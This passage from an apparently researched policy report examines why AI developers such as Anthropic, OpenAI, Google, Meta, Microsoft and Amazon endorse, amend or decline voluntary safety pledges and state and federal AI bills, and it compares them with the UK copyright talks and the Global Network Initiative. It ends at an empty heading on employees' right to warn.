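The simplest possibility is that the organizers wanted only the companies with the most advanced models. Microsoft has long relied on OpenAI's models, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's. Nvidia signed even though it is mainly a chipmaker, but Huang had helped write the text. Some companies may also have had too little time. A company whose lawyers want to examine a promise first could easily miss a deadline of a few days, even if it had no objection.

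A serious objection seems less likely, because neither company avoids White House pledges in general. SiliconANGLE's *Big tech companies sign Trump’s voluntary pledge to protect Americans* (2026) reports that in March 2026 both joined other technology companies there in promising to pay for the electricity generation that their data centres need. That pledge was not legally binding either, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*. Microsoft has also agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of its models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. That is arguably more intrusive than an evaluation by an auditor the company hires itself.

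Fear of lawsuits is a fairly weak explanation for the two absences. Four of the six signers were already defendants in the antitrust suit, filed eleven days earlier, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They still signed the joint text, although it contained no promise about the pace of development.

Microsoft and Amazon did not endorse the text, but that is the only part of the test they clearly meet. Meta and Nvidia, the companies with the best-documented drafting roles, both signed, so the accord offers no example of a developer declining to sign a text it helped draft.

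The accord has become somewhat more demanding since September. LaCasse reports that in early December the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on dates for all four layers. The companies are supposed to have internal safety teams and arrangements for outside evaluation by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences for a company that misses a date are unknown.

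The companies signed a page with no timeline, then agreed to one about nine weeks later. A company that had already signed would have found it awkward to refuse the dates while its rivals accepted them. This is a mild example of the precedent effect. The text they had accepted became the starting point for a stricter request, but the dates only set deadlines for existing duties. Microsoft and Amazon have avoided the deadlines by not signing, though there is no sign that they stayed out for that reason.

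### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting about AI safety at the Élysée Palace. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that around 50 people joined by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The resulting declaration contains promises from governments and researchers as well as companies. The signers say they will build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and warn each other about serious incidents. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

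The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is much firmer on some subjects than on others.

| Subject | What developers accept |
|---|---|
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | They commit to disclosing them |
| Shutdown | They commit to mechanisms for stopping models within their control, including during training and internal use |
| Outside evaluation | They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices |
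| Removal of a model's safeguards | They acknowledge the risk, and the value of models with openly released weights |
| Serious incidents | They "recognize the value" of strengthening the present reporting arrangements |

The shutdown promise is the most concrete. It covers models that a company has not released, and an investigator could check whether the mechanism exists. The promise on outside evaluation is so qualified that a company could refuse almost any evaluator without breaking it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

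A more general sentence in the declaration might worry a company's lawyers more than anything in the table. It commits signers to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognize, under those authorities' supervision. Many of these standards don't exist yet. The declaration also doesn't specify which country's authorities have jurisdiction when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in several others. A cautious lawyer could read the sentence as a promise to obey rules that nobody has written yet, and a company concerned about precedent should be most reluctant to make that kind of promise.

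It is not publicly known who wrote the declaration. It describes what "today's discussions" had highlighted, but the Élysée, the French president's office, published it the same evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), so somebody must have prepared most of it in advance. It may also have been edited late, since the French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities and the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not. The qualifications about existing practices are what one would expect a company to ask for, but diplomats could have written them without companies' help.

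There is no evidence that Google or Meta took part in the drafting, or even in the meeting. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists leaders from seven AI companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Sakana AI. Macron may not have invited Google or Meta. Three days before the meeting, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that he was inviting European AI practitioners and researchers. That description would exclude Google and Meta, but also OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives took part, so it is a poor guide to the final guest list.

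Google or Meta could have had some influence earlier. The Élysée presents the meeting as a continuation of talks between heads of government and the leaders of AI labs at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. If either company proposed something there that ended up in the declaration, it had a small drafting role. But that would be hard to prove without a record of the talks, and a conversation five months before the declaration appeared is much less involvement than negotiating its clauses.

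The published lists of signers differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's list has ten companies: the seven at the meeting plus Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia. Government.nl's list, published the next day, leaves out Sakana AI, possibly by mistake. It also adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the six governments on the Canadian list. The leaders of all three had attended the meeting, so their absence from the first list evidently did not mean they had refused to sign.

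Google and Meta are on neither list, but they could probably have signed even if Macron did not invite them to the meeting. Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia signed although the Élysée did not list them as present, and the Canadian government described the declaration as open to new endorsements. Without evidence that Google or Meta influenced the text, their absences are useful mainly as a baseline, like those of Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek from the EU code.

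The reports of the meeting give no reason for Google's or Meta's absence. The burden of the promises probably did not deter Google, which had signed the whole EU code, a text that is stricter about outside evaluators and sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The burden more plausibly explains Meta's absence, since Meta had refused that code, but it had accepted outside evaluation in the White House accord six weeks earlier. Both companies had also signed the 2024 Seoul AI summit's Frontier Safety Commitments, which the Paris declaration cites as part of its groundwork.

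The US government's position may have mattered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, although Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone. A company anxious to please Washington might have stayed away for that reason, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had as much reason to care about Washington's opinion, and they signed. Google and Meta may also have seen little benefit in joining another government's declaration, in which case they had no particular objection to explain.

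### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are the least demanding of the three texts. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the requirements that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans always stay in control, because the "stakes are ultimate". According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, other principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and call prudence at the frontier common sense. The principles also include sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly.

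These statements describe what AI should be like and do not commit any company to a specific action by a specific date. LaCasse paraphrases one as something developers "will" do, which makes it sound more like a promise than the Associated Press version does. Even if a company signed it, a text this general would add very little to the company's legal exposure.

It is hard to tell how much the developers contributed to the text. LaCasse credits the Ditchley Foundation with drafting the principles, but the foundation says it facilitated the confidential discussions in which they evolved after the King's meeting in September. It lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors. It does not name Meta or xAI, although it also refers to "other major technology companies". It has not said what each participant proposed, and this is hard to infer from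 the text. Developers would have welcomed the line about AI as an engine of progress, for example, but so would many ministers and economists.

Contributing to the principles could be worthwhile even though they bind nobody, because officials often borrow from existing texts. ABC News reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Nobody has announced that the agreement will draw on the King's principles. Still, a company that expects negotiations like these would want its view of AI in a text the British hosts already know and like.

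Other accounts give little support to the BBC's description of the companies as signatories. Reuters says the principles were developed with the companies, and the Associated Press mentions only that their representatives were "on hand" for the publication. The Ditchley Foundation does not mention signatures either, and it almost certainly would have if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia had signed.

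A text without signatures lets a company associate itself with a cause without making a promise. Its representatives attend a reception at Buckingham Palace, its name appears in news coverage of the principles, and its executives may praise them. Osborne, for instance, said that those who build AI have a responsibility to ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress". OpenAI did not formally agree to any of the ten principles, however, so a critic who thinks it has broken one can call it inconsistent but can't point to a commitment it made. Hassabis, whose company also contributed, told Reuters he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to deeper human questions, a sentiment that commits a developer to very little.

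The worked example shows why a company might prefer this arrangement. In it, signing brought gains of 5 and costs of 6, a net loss of 1. Suppose that contributing without signing brings a reputation gain of only 1, and no costs beyond the time already spent on the talks. The company is then better off by 2 than if it had signed. It may do better still if reporters describe it as a signatory, because it then gets some of the credit for signing.

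But the credit should be small if the audience understands the arrangement. A careless developer can attend a reception and praise human dignity as easily as a careful one, so by Spence's reasoning an observer learns almost nothing about a company's safety practices from its attendance.

Nobody is known to have asked the contributors to sign, so none of this counts as a refusal. The case also only loosely meets the requirement that the companies influenced the text, because the foundation acknowledges their contributions without linking them to any specific wording.

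Refusals could still explain why the principles were not opened for signature. According to the Ditchley Foundation, the September meeting considered whether a set of principles "could be collectively championed". Championing a text is more than welcoming it, so the organizers may have hoped for formal support at first and dropped the idea when companies objected. If so, some developers did decline, but privately and before the text was final. This is still speculation, and the best evidence for it would be an early draft with a space for signatures.

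## Case evidence: safety bills that developers helped to amend

State bills leave a much clearer record of what companies asked for than the Dumfries House Principles do. Companies send legislators their requests in letters, many of which become public, and California publishes every version of a bill, so readers can compare them. In 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators requesting changes to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It got roughly half of what it wanted, then sent the governor a second letter that stopped short of asking him to sign the bill.

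A company has different incentives with a bill than with a pledge because a law also binds its rivals. Supporting a bill also adds almost nothing to litigation exposure, since a company makes no promise to customers when it writes to a governor. Fear of lawsuits can make a company dislike a bill, but it can't explain why a company would withhold support from a bill it likes.

### What Anthropic asked for in SB 1047

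Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By the summer it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would each have to adopt a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing their models and preventing catastrophes. The state could sue for large penalties if the plan fell short of the bill's standards, even if the model had harmed no one. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance for the plans.

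In a letter of 23 July headed "Support if Amended", Anthropic (2024) objected most to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety was so new that the state could easily be wrong about what works. The company's leaders had spent months writing its Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

Anthropic wanted companies to decide what went into their plans, and the state to punish them mainly for having no plan or lying about it. If a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

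Legislators amended the bill in mid-August, with these results for Anthropic's main requests.

| Request in July | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but some of its powers moved to another state agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or dishonest plans and imminent catastrophes | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
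| Make the quality of a company's plan count in deciding liability after a catastrophe | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Adopted |
| Cover a modified version of a model as a new model only if the changes cost at least $10 million | Adopted in substance |
| Delete the duty of cloud providers to check their customers' identity | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Not adopted |
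| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not adopted |

The California bill provides much better evidence of influence than anything available for the EU code. Anthropic requested specific changes before the bill was amended, and the bill's author, Wiener, acknowledged them. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him as saying, "We accepted a number of very reasonable amendments". He believed the amendments met the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry", so other companies had presumably asked for some of the same changes.

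### The August letter and the veto

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It said the bill would help by requiring companies to publish their plans and be honest about them, basing liability partly on how good the plans were, and giving developers more reason to invest in safety research.

Anthropic's remaining worries were mostly about the discretion the bill gave officials. A state agency could now issue binding requirements for the private auditors who would check developers, and Anthropic feared that badly written requirements would distract auditors from safety. It thought the burdens were "likely to be manageable" if officials used their powers judiciously. Overall, it believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

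Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) fairly describes the letter as support with reservations, but the letter is a weaker endorsement than a signature. Anthropic offered a list of pros and cons to help inform Newsom's decision and did not recommend what he should decide.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated the same day, arguing that Congress should regulate the most advanced AI and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. If he was right, no amendment could have won OpenAI's support, because it objected to California making the rules.

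Google and Meta had also sent Wiener their objections. Meta argued that developers would be reluctant to release model weights if they were liable for what other people did with their models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would probably have covered, called the decision tough but supported the bill. His was the clearest support from an AI developer, although xAI has no documented part in the amendments. The company with the best-documented drafting role gave a hedged answer.

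The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting.

### Was Anthropic unsure, or did it get its changes for free?

Anthropic may simply have been unsure about a bill that had changed a great deal in a month. In July it had promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its changes, and warned that it "may or may not" do so if they made only some, which is what happened. Some people who weren't selling AI models also had doubts about the amended bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter of 19 August but still saw "substantial problems" in how the bill worked, though their senior member, Zoe Lofgren,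 represented part of Silicon Valley.

Anthropic's later conduct is also consistent with its uncertainty being real. In August 2024 it told Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew what worked. A company that had invented its doubts to avoid regulation would have had little reason to say when they might end. Two years later, Anthropic was supporting compulsory audits.

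A less charitable view is that Anthropic took the amendments without giving support in return. "May or may not" was a strong bargaining position, because it gave Wiener a reason to concede as much as he could but left him unsure how much would be enough. Once the legislature had weakened the bill, he could hardly restore the old text just because Anthropic's letter disappointed him.

In December 2026 Amodei gave his own account in a long post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 published in translation as *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He says that he worked on the bill for hours a day over several weeks and wrote most of Anthropic's suggested amendments himself. Anthropic had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company became neutral or supportive, so it tried to soften the industry's opposition. He thinks it nearly succeeded. After sending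 the August letter, he phoned Newsom to restate Anthropic's position.

Amodei was answering critics of Anthropic's record, so his account is hardly neutral. But if it is broadly accurate, Anthropic's influence required work and private lobbying that don't appear in the letters.

It suggests another reason for the lukewarm letter. He describes Anthropic as not yet a large company, so its full endorsement would not have met the condition he thought Newsom cared about. He also says that one investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. Suppose, with invented figures, that the law was worth 10 to Anthropic and that an enthusiastic letter would have raised the chance of Newsom signing by 5 percentage points, making the letter worth 0.5. If the letter would have lost Anthropic 1 in goodwill among investors and partners, Anthropic would have held back even though it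 wanted the law.

The charge that Anthropic gave nothing in return seems too harsh, because the company told the governor that the bill was probably worth having while OpenAI, Google and Meta were objecting to it. Still, Anthropic did not ask him to sign it, which would have taken only one more sentence.

### Why Anthropic endorsed SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts to recommend an approach. Senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53, a narrower bill he had already introduced, to follow their advice. His office announced the change on 9 July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

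| Subject | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Damages if a developer's violation led to a catastrophe, with the quality of its safety plan as a factor | No new liability for catastrophes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Prescribed conduct | Reasonable care, the ability to shut a model down, no release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable, yearly outside audits | Following a safety framework that the company writes itself |
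| Transparency | A public version of the safety plan and of audit reports | A public framework, a report on each new model, no materially false statements |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have fallen from $100 million to $1 million. If the risk of lawsuits had been Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047, the lower penalty and the missing liability clause would explain its change of attitude.

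Anthropic had asked for the liability clause. In July 2024 it called shared liability the core of its proposal, and in August it counted the clause among the bill's benefits. The large penalties it objected to were for cases in which nobody had been harmed. Anthropic may have been comfortable with liability partly because it thought its plan was better than its rivals'. If so, a rule that rewards good plans would have helped it compete.

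A better explanation, and the one Anthropic gave, is that the two bills required different conduct. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for using disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It had made the same complaint in July 2024, long before it needed to justify supporting one bill more warmly than the other. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had requested a year earlier.

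The low cost of compliance explains Anthropic's support for SB 53 almost as well, because the company already published a safety framework and reports on its models. Politics may have mattered too. Governor Newsom had commissioned the advice behind the bill, which made a veto less likely, so Anthropic ran less risk of annoying its investors over a bill that would fail.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. A requirement for outside audits was removed days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Amodei, in a post translated by 凤凰网科技, instead attributes the compromise to Wiener's need to get a second large developer to be at least neutral. He says Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which fed into the bill.

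Amodei does not name that company. If the story is true, a developer got a weaker law in exchange for not opposing it, and left no letter of support or opposition as evidence. Any count of endorsements would miss such deals, even though legislators may care more about avoiding a powerful company's opposition than about winning its praise.

SB 53 also suggests that the fear of precedent has some basis. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that, to create a level playing field, the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. But the bill also covers large developers that made no such commitments.

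### The Massachusetts proposal

Amodei says that Anthropic always saw SB 53 as a first step, and that its passage helped the company promote stronger bills in five other states, including Massachusetts. Illinois went further than California in 2026 by requiring outside audits. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed in May, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

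Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about a section of an economic development bill that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July. The section would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the findings would be public but that the state couldn't use them to halt development. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted states to follow Illinois instead, and warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sided with OpenAI, but Google's reasons are less clear.

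Illinois auditors check once a year whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. In Massachusetts, evaluators would also judge for themselves how dangerous a model is, about three times a year. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

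Compliance cost explains OpenAI's choices well. The company accepted the cheaper audit and opposed the more expensive one, much as Meta signed the European code closest to its existing practice. The risk of lawsuits could also have played a part, since a public finding that a model might help someone kill 50 people would be valuable evidence for anyone who later sued. OpenAI did not raise that concern in Ryan's report, but doing so would have been awkward.

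Anthropic also treated SB 53 as a base for stricter bills elsewhere, whereas OpenAI treated the Illinois law as the standard that other states should match and not exceed. A company worried about precedent may therefore do better to endorse a moderate bill than to oppose every bill, because it can then cite the moderate one when someone proposes something stricter.

There is no record of OpenAI or Google changing the Massachusetts proposal, so their opposition to it doesn't count as declining to endorse a text they helped draft. The proposal may also never become law. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the state House passed its version without the AI section, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the bills since 30 July. If they don't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill dies.

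### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model. Independent evaluators would check the models, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

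The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, names SB 53 and the Illinois law among them, both of which Anthropic had endorsed. The draft would presumably have overridden the Massachusetts reviews too, if they had passed. A company gives up much less by praising a strict state bill if it hopes Congress will soon replace it. But Anthropic had said openly when it endorsed SB 53 that it preferred federal rules.

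Hashim considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. The draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, so developers could choose the easiest audit. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that courts would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how releasing the model might harm the public. Hashim did consider parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including the rules on security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

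Anthropic first stood by its draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him presenting the draft as a translation of Anthropic's published proposals that left out some of what the company wanted. By December Amodei was saying that the draft had not been meant even as a first draft of a full safety law, and that he had not read it.

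In this case, Anthropic wrote the whole text and still backed away from part of it. The obvious cause is the reaction of safety advocates, whose approval Anthropic has long sought. The draft had not become more expensive or legally risky in those few days.

The draft also helps show what Anthropic disliked about SB 1047. In July 2024, Anthropic asked California to abolish the agency that would guide safety plans, and to let the state act before any harm occurred largely in cases of dishonesty or imminent catastrophe. Two years later, its own bill gave the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards and again allowed the government to block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic therefore did not invent its wariness of official discretion as an excuse for one bill. It is harder to say whether that wariness comes from principle or self-protection, particularly because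 Anthropic believed by 2026 that parts of the government were hostile to it.

Amodei defends the court requirement on safety grounds, arguing that agencies with unlimited power to block products often become lax, while those that must justify their decisions to a court work more rigorously. He may be right, but this doesn't answer Calvin's objection, because a court could review each decision just as rigorously while requiring the developer to show that its model is safe, rather than the government to show that it is dangerous.

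In the same post he commits Anthropic to supporting mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve themselves, and powers to delay or block a release on safety grounds. He also says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. These positions are considerably stricter than the leaked draft, and Anthropic has said it will judge state and federal bills by how closely they match these positions.

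## Case evidence: commitments on copyright, free expression and employees' rights

A promise to test AI models for dangerous abilities protects the general public, so no particular person is well placed to sue if a developer breaks it. But when a developer breaks a promise to authors, users or employees, identifiable people can lose money or a job, and some of them already have lawyers. If developers decline commitments mainly because of the risk of being sued, they are likely to resist promises to these groups more than they resist safety pledges.

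Such promises can also be expensive to keep, which complicates the comparison. Licensing training data could cost a developer a great deal even if nobody sued. A promise that costs little to keep would be a better test, and the closest example concerns whistleblowing.

### The UK talks on copyright

In 2022 the UK government planned to let anyone copy protected works for data mining, which is the automated analysis of large collections of text or images and includes AI training. Copyright owners could not have opted out. Slaughter and May's *Code of Practice on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the government dropped the plan after a backlash from the creative industries. In March 2023 it announced a voluntary code of practice instead. According to Computer Weekly, an AI company that committed to the code could expect a reasonable licence in return.

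The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the agency responsible for copyright policy, chaired a working group that first met on 5 June 2023. Complete Music Update's *Planned UK code of practice on copyright and AI shelved* (2024) names IBM, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the image-generator developer Stability AI among the technology companies. Wolters Kluwer's *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice* adds OpenAI, and lists the BBC, Getty Images, UK Music and the Copyright Licensing Agency on the other side. The UK government warned in *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023) that legislation "could be considered" if the two sides failed to agree.

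The group's terms of reference did not require participants to endorse the result, either personally or for their employers, so a developer could help write the code and decide later whether to adopt it. The group never agreed on a text, even though this freedom should have made agreement easier. Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, records that the group asked the IPO for more time to prepare a draft. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI copyright code initiative abandoned* reports that the whole group last met on 12 October 2023. On 6 February 2024 the government announced that the group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code".

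The IPO published no minutes, agendas or drafts, so outsiders can't tell which side rejected what, but the general disagreement was publicly known. The code was supposed to make licences for data mining easier to get. Many AI companies argued that they didn't need licences, because exceptions to copyright or the American doctrine of fair use already covered training, while the creative industries insisted that the law already required permission. To agree on a code, each side would have had to give up something it believed it already had. Paul Joseph, a lawyer at Linklaters, said that "it was difficult to understand what the code was intended to achieve".

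Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the talks had found some "commonality" on transparency. That is plausible, since a developer can say what data it used without conceding that it needed permission.

### Lawsuits as an obstacle to agreement

Getty had sued Stability AI in January 2023, according to Press Gazette, so two of the companies trying to write the code were opponents in court. If Stability had accepted a code under which developers should get licences for training data, Getty's lawyers would have wanted to quote it in the case.

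A pending lawsuit also changes the signing decision in the worked example, because signing may make the company more likely to lose a claim it already faces. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer would lose 1,000 if the courts ruled against it, and that signing raises the chance of such a ruling by one percentage point. Signing then adds 10 in expected losses, twice the 5 that the company gained in reputation and lighter supervision.

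A code can avoid this problem by stating that signers admit nothing about the law, and companies often settle lawsuits on those terms. OpenAI licensed articles from the Financial Times in 2024 while The New York Times was suing it. Such a deal sets a price for one publisher's work and leaves the developer free to argue that it needed no licence. A code covering every rights holder would have been harder to reconcile with that argument and probably much more expensive to follow.

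The lawsuits probably made agreement harder without being the main obstacle, since the creative industries had been fighting the proposed exception for months before Getty sued.

Rights holders also had a reason to wait, because a court might have given them more than the code would, though so far that hasn't happened. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in the UK, and it lost most of its remaining claims in the High Court in 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. American law is also unsettled. A federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research start-up in 2026, but stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw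 Content Fight*.

### UK policy since the talks

The government tried again in December 2024, with a consultation on four options. It preferred an exception for data mining that would let copyright owners opt out, combined with transparency rules. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports that 3% of respondents backed that option. Creators thought opting out would be impractical, and some AI companies thought the plan was more restrictive than other countries' rules. Ministers withdrew their preference in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, and acknowledged that there was no consensus.

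Most respondents wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data, and the creative industries strongly supported making this compulsory. Technology companies also supported transparency, but wanted commitments to be high-level and industry-led. A high-level statement such as "we train on public web data" is of little use to an author who wants to know whether a developer copied a particular book, whereas a list of sources could lead to a lawsuit. The companies' preference is consistent with litigation exposure as an explanation, although a company might also want to hide its sources from rivals.

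Developers have kept talking to the UK government. Its records show OpenAI, Meta and Google at a 2025 session with the BBC, Sony Music and the Publishers Association. A later session, on 4 December, was about possible licensing reforms, so companies were not there to approve a finished code.

By autumn 2026 the law had not changed. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose training data, and the government replied in August that it was still considering whether there was a role for one. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, wrote in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that it was unclear which minister was responsible for the subject. Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026) reports that almost 40 independent publishers sent letters of claim to several leading developers in February.

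The threat to legislate if the talks failed has so far produced no law. A developer that discounted the threat in 2023 was right, and had little reason to make concessions to prevent legislation. Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse* reports that a Lords committee later criticised the government's "failed series of roundtables" and argued that its inaction amounted to endorsing the technology companies' practices. The collapse of the code left developers free to carry on much as before, while authors who wanted payment still had to negotiate or sue.

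### Telecommunications companies and the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is an older case that shows what can happen after a company declines to sign. It is a group of technology companies, human rights organisations, investors and academics. MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative* describes it as a framework for companies that receive government requests to block content or hand over private information. GNI grew out of criticism of internet companies' conduct in China and elsewhere, and its members accept independent assessments of how well they follow its principles. GNI's *Our Approach* says the founders deliberated for more than two years before the launch in October 2008.

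Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the founding companies. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them jail the journalist Shi Tao, and in 2007 it settled a lawsuit over such disclosures. Being sued evidently doesn't always deter a company from making new commitments, and may make it want a procedure it can defend the next time.

The organisers named Vodafone as a participant when they announced the talks in January 2007, but it was not a founding member. It is less clear whether other telecommunications companies took part in the talks and then didn't join. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global Network Initiative* (2008) notes that coverage of the launch also referred to France Telecom, AT&T, Verizon and others, but this doesn't show that they had been in the talks.

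Vodafone's reasons are poorly documented. One likely reason is that telephone companies depend more on governments than websites do. They need licences, and they have staff and equipment in the countries they serve. A mobile operator can't move its masts to another country the way Google moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010.

The principles that telephone companies later wrote for themselves support this explanation. Several operators and equipment makers began meeting in 2011 as the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue. In March 2013 they published ten guiding principles on free expression and privacy, which applied only as far as domestic law and the companies' licences allowed. Companies were to report on their own progress rather than undergo GNI's independent assessments.

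At the same time, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and the Industry Dialogue began a two-year collaboration. GNI listed eight companies in the Industry Dialogue, including Vodafone, France Telecom-Orange, Telefónica and Telenor. Google welcomed the arrangement, and its *A new free expression dialogue* (2013) says the company had hoped from the beginning that GNI would find common ground with other companies.

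Seven telecommunications companies became observers at the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in February 2016, a one-year status that precedes full membership (Global Network Initiative, 2016). In 2017 seven companies, including Vodafone, committed to GNI's own principles in what GNI called a "milestone expansion". Vodafone took about ten years to go from the first talks to full membership.

Vodafone would have counted as refusing to join GNI in 2009, but not in 2018. So a developer that stays out of a commitment today may only want more time, or terms that suit its business better. Meta, for example, could still sign the EU code for general-purpose AI, although it publicly attacked the code and Vodafone had not attacked GNI in that way.

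GNI is only partly comparable to commitments by AI developers. It asks companies to resist governments on behalf of their own users, who will probably think better of them for it, and it sets out procedures without giving users a new right to sue. A copyright commitment would benefit people with whom the developer is in direct conflict. Still, Google and Microsoft, both now major AI developers, were early members of GNI and were willing to let outsiders assess how they treated users' rights.

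### Employees' right to warn

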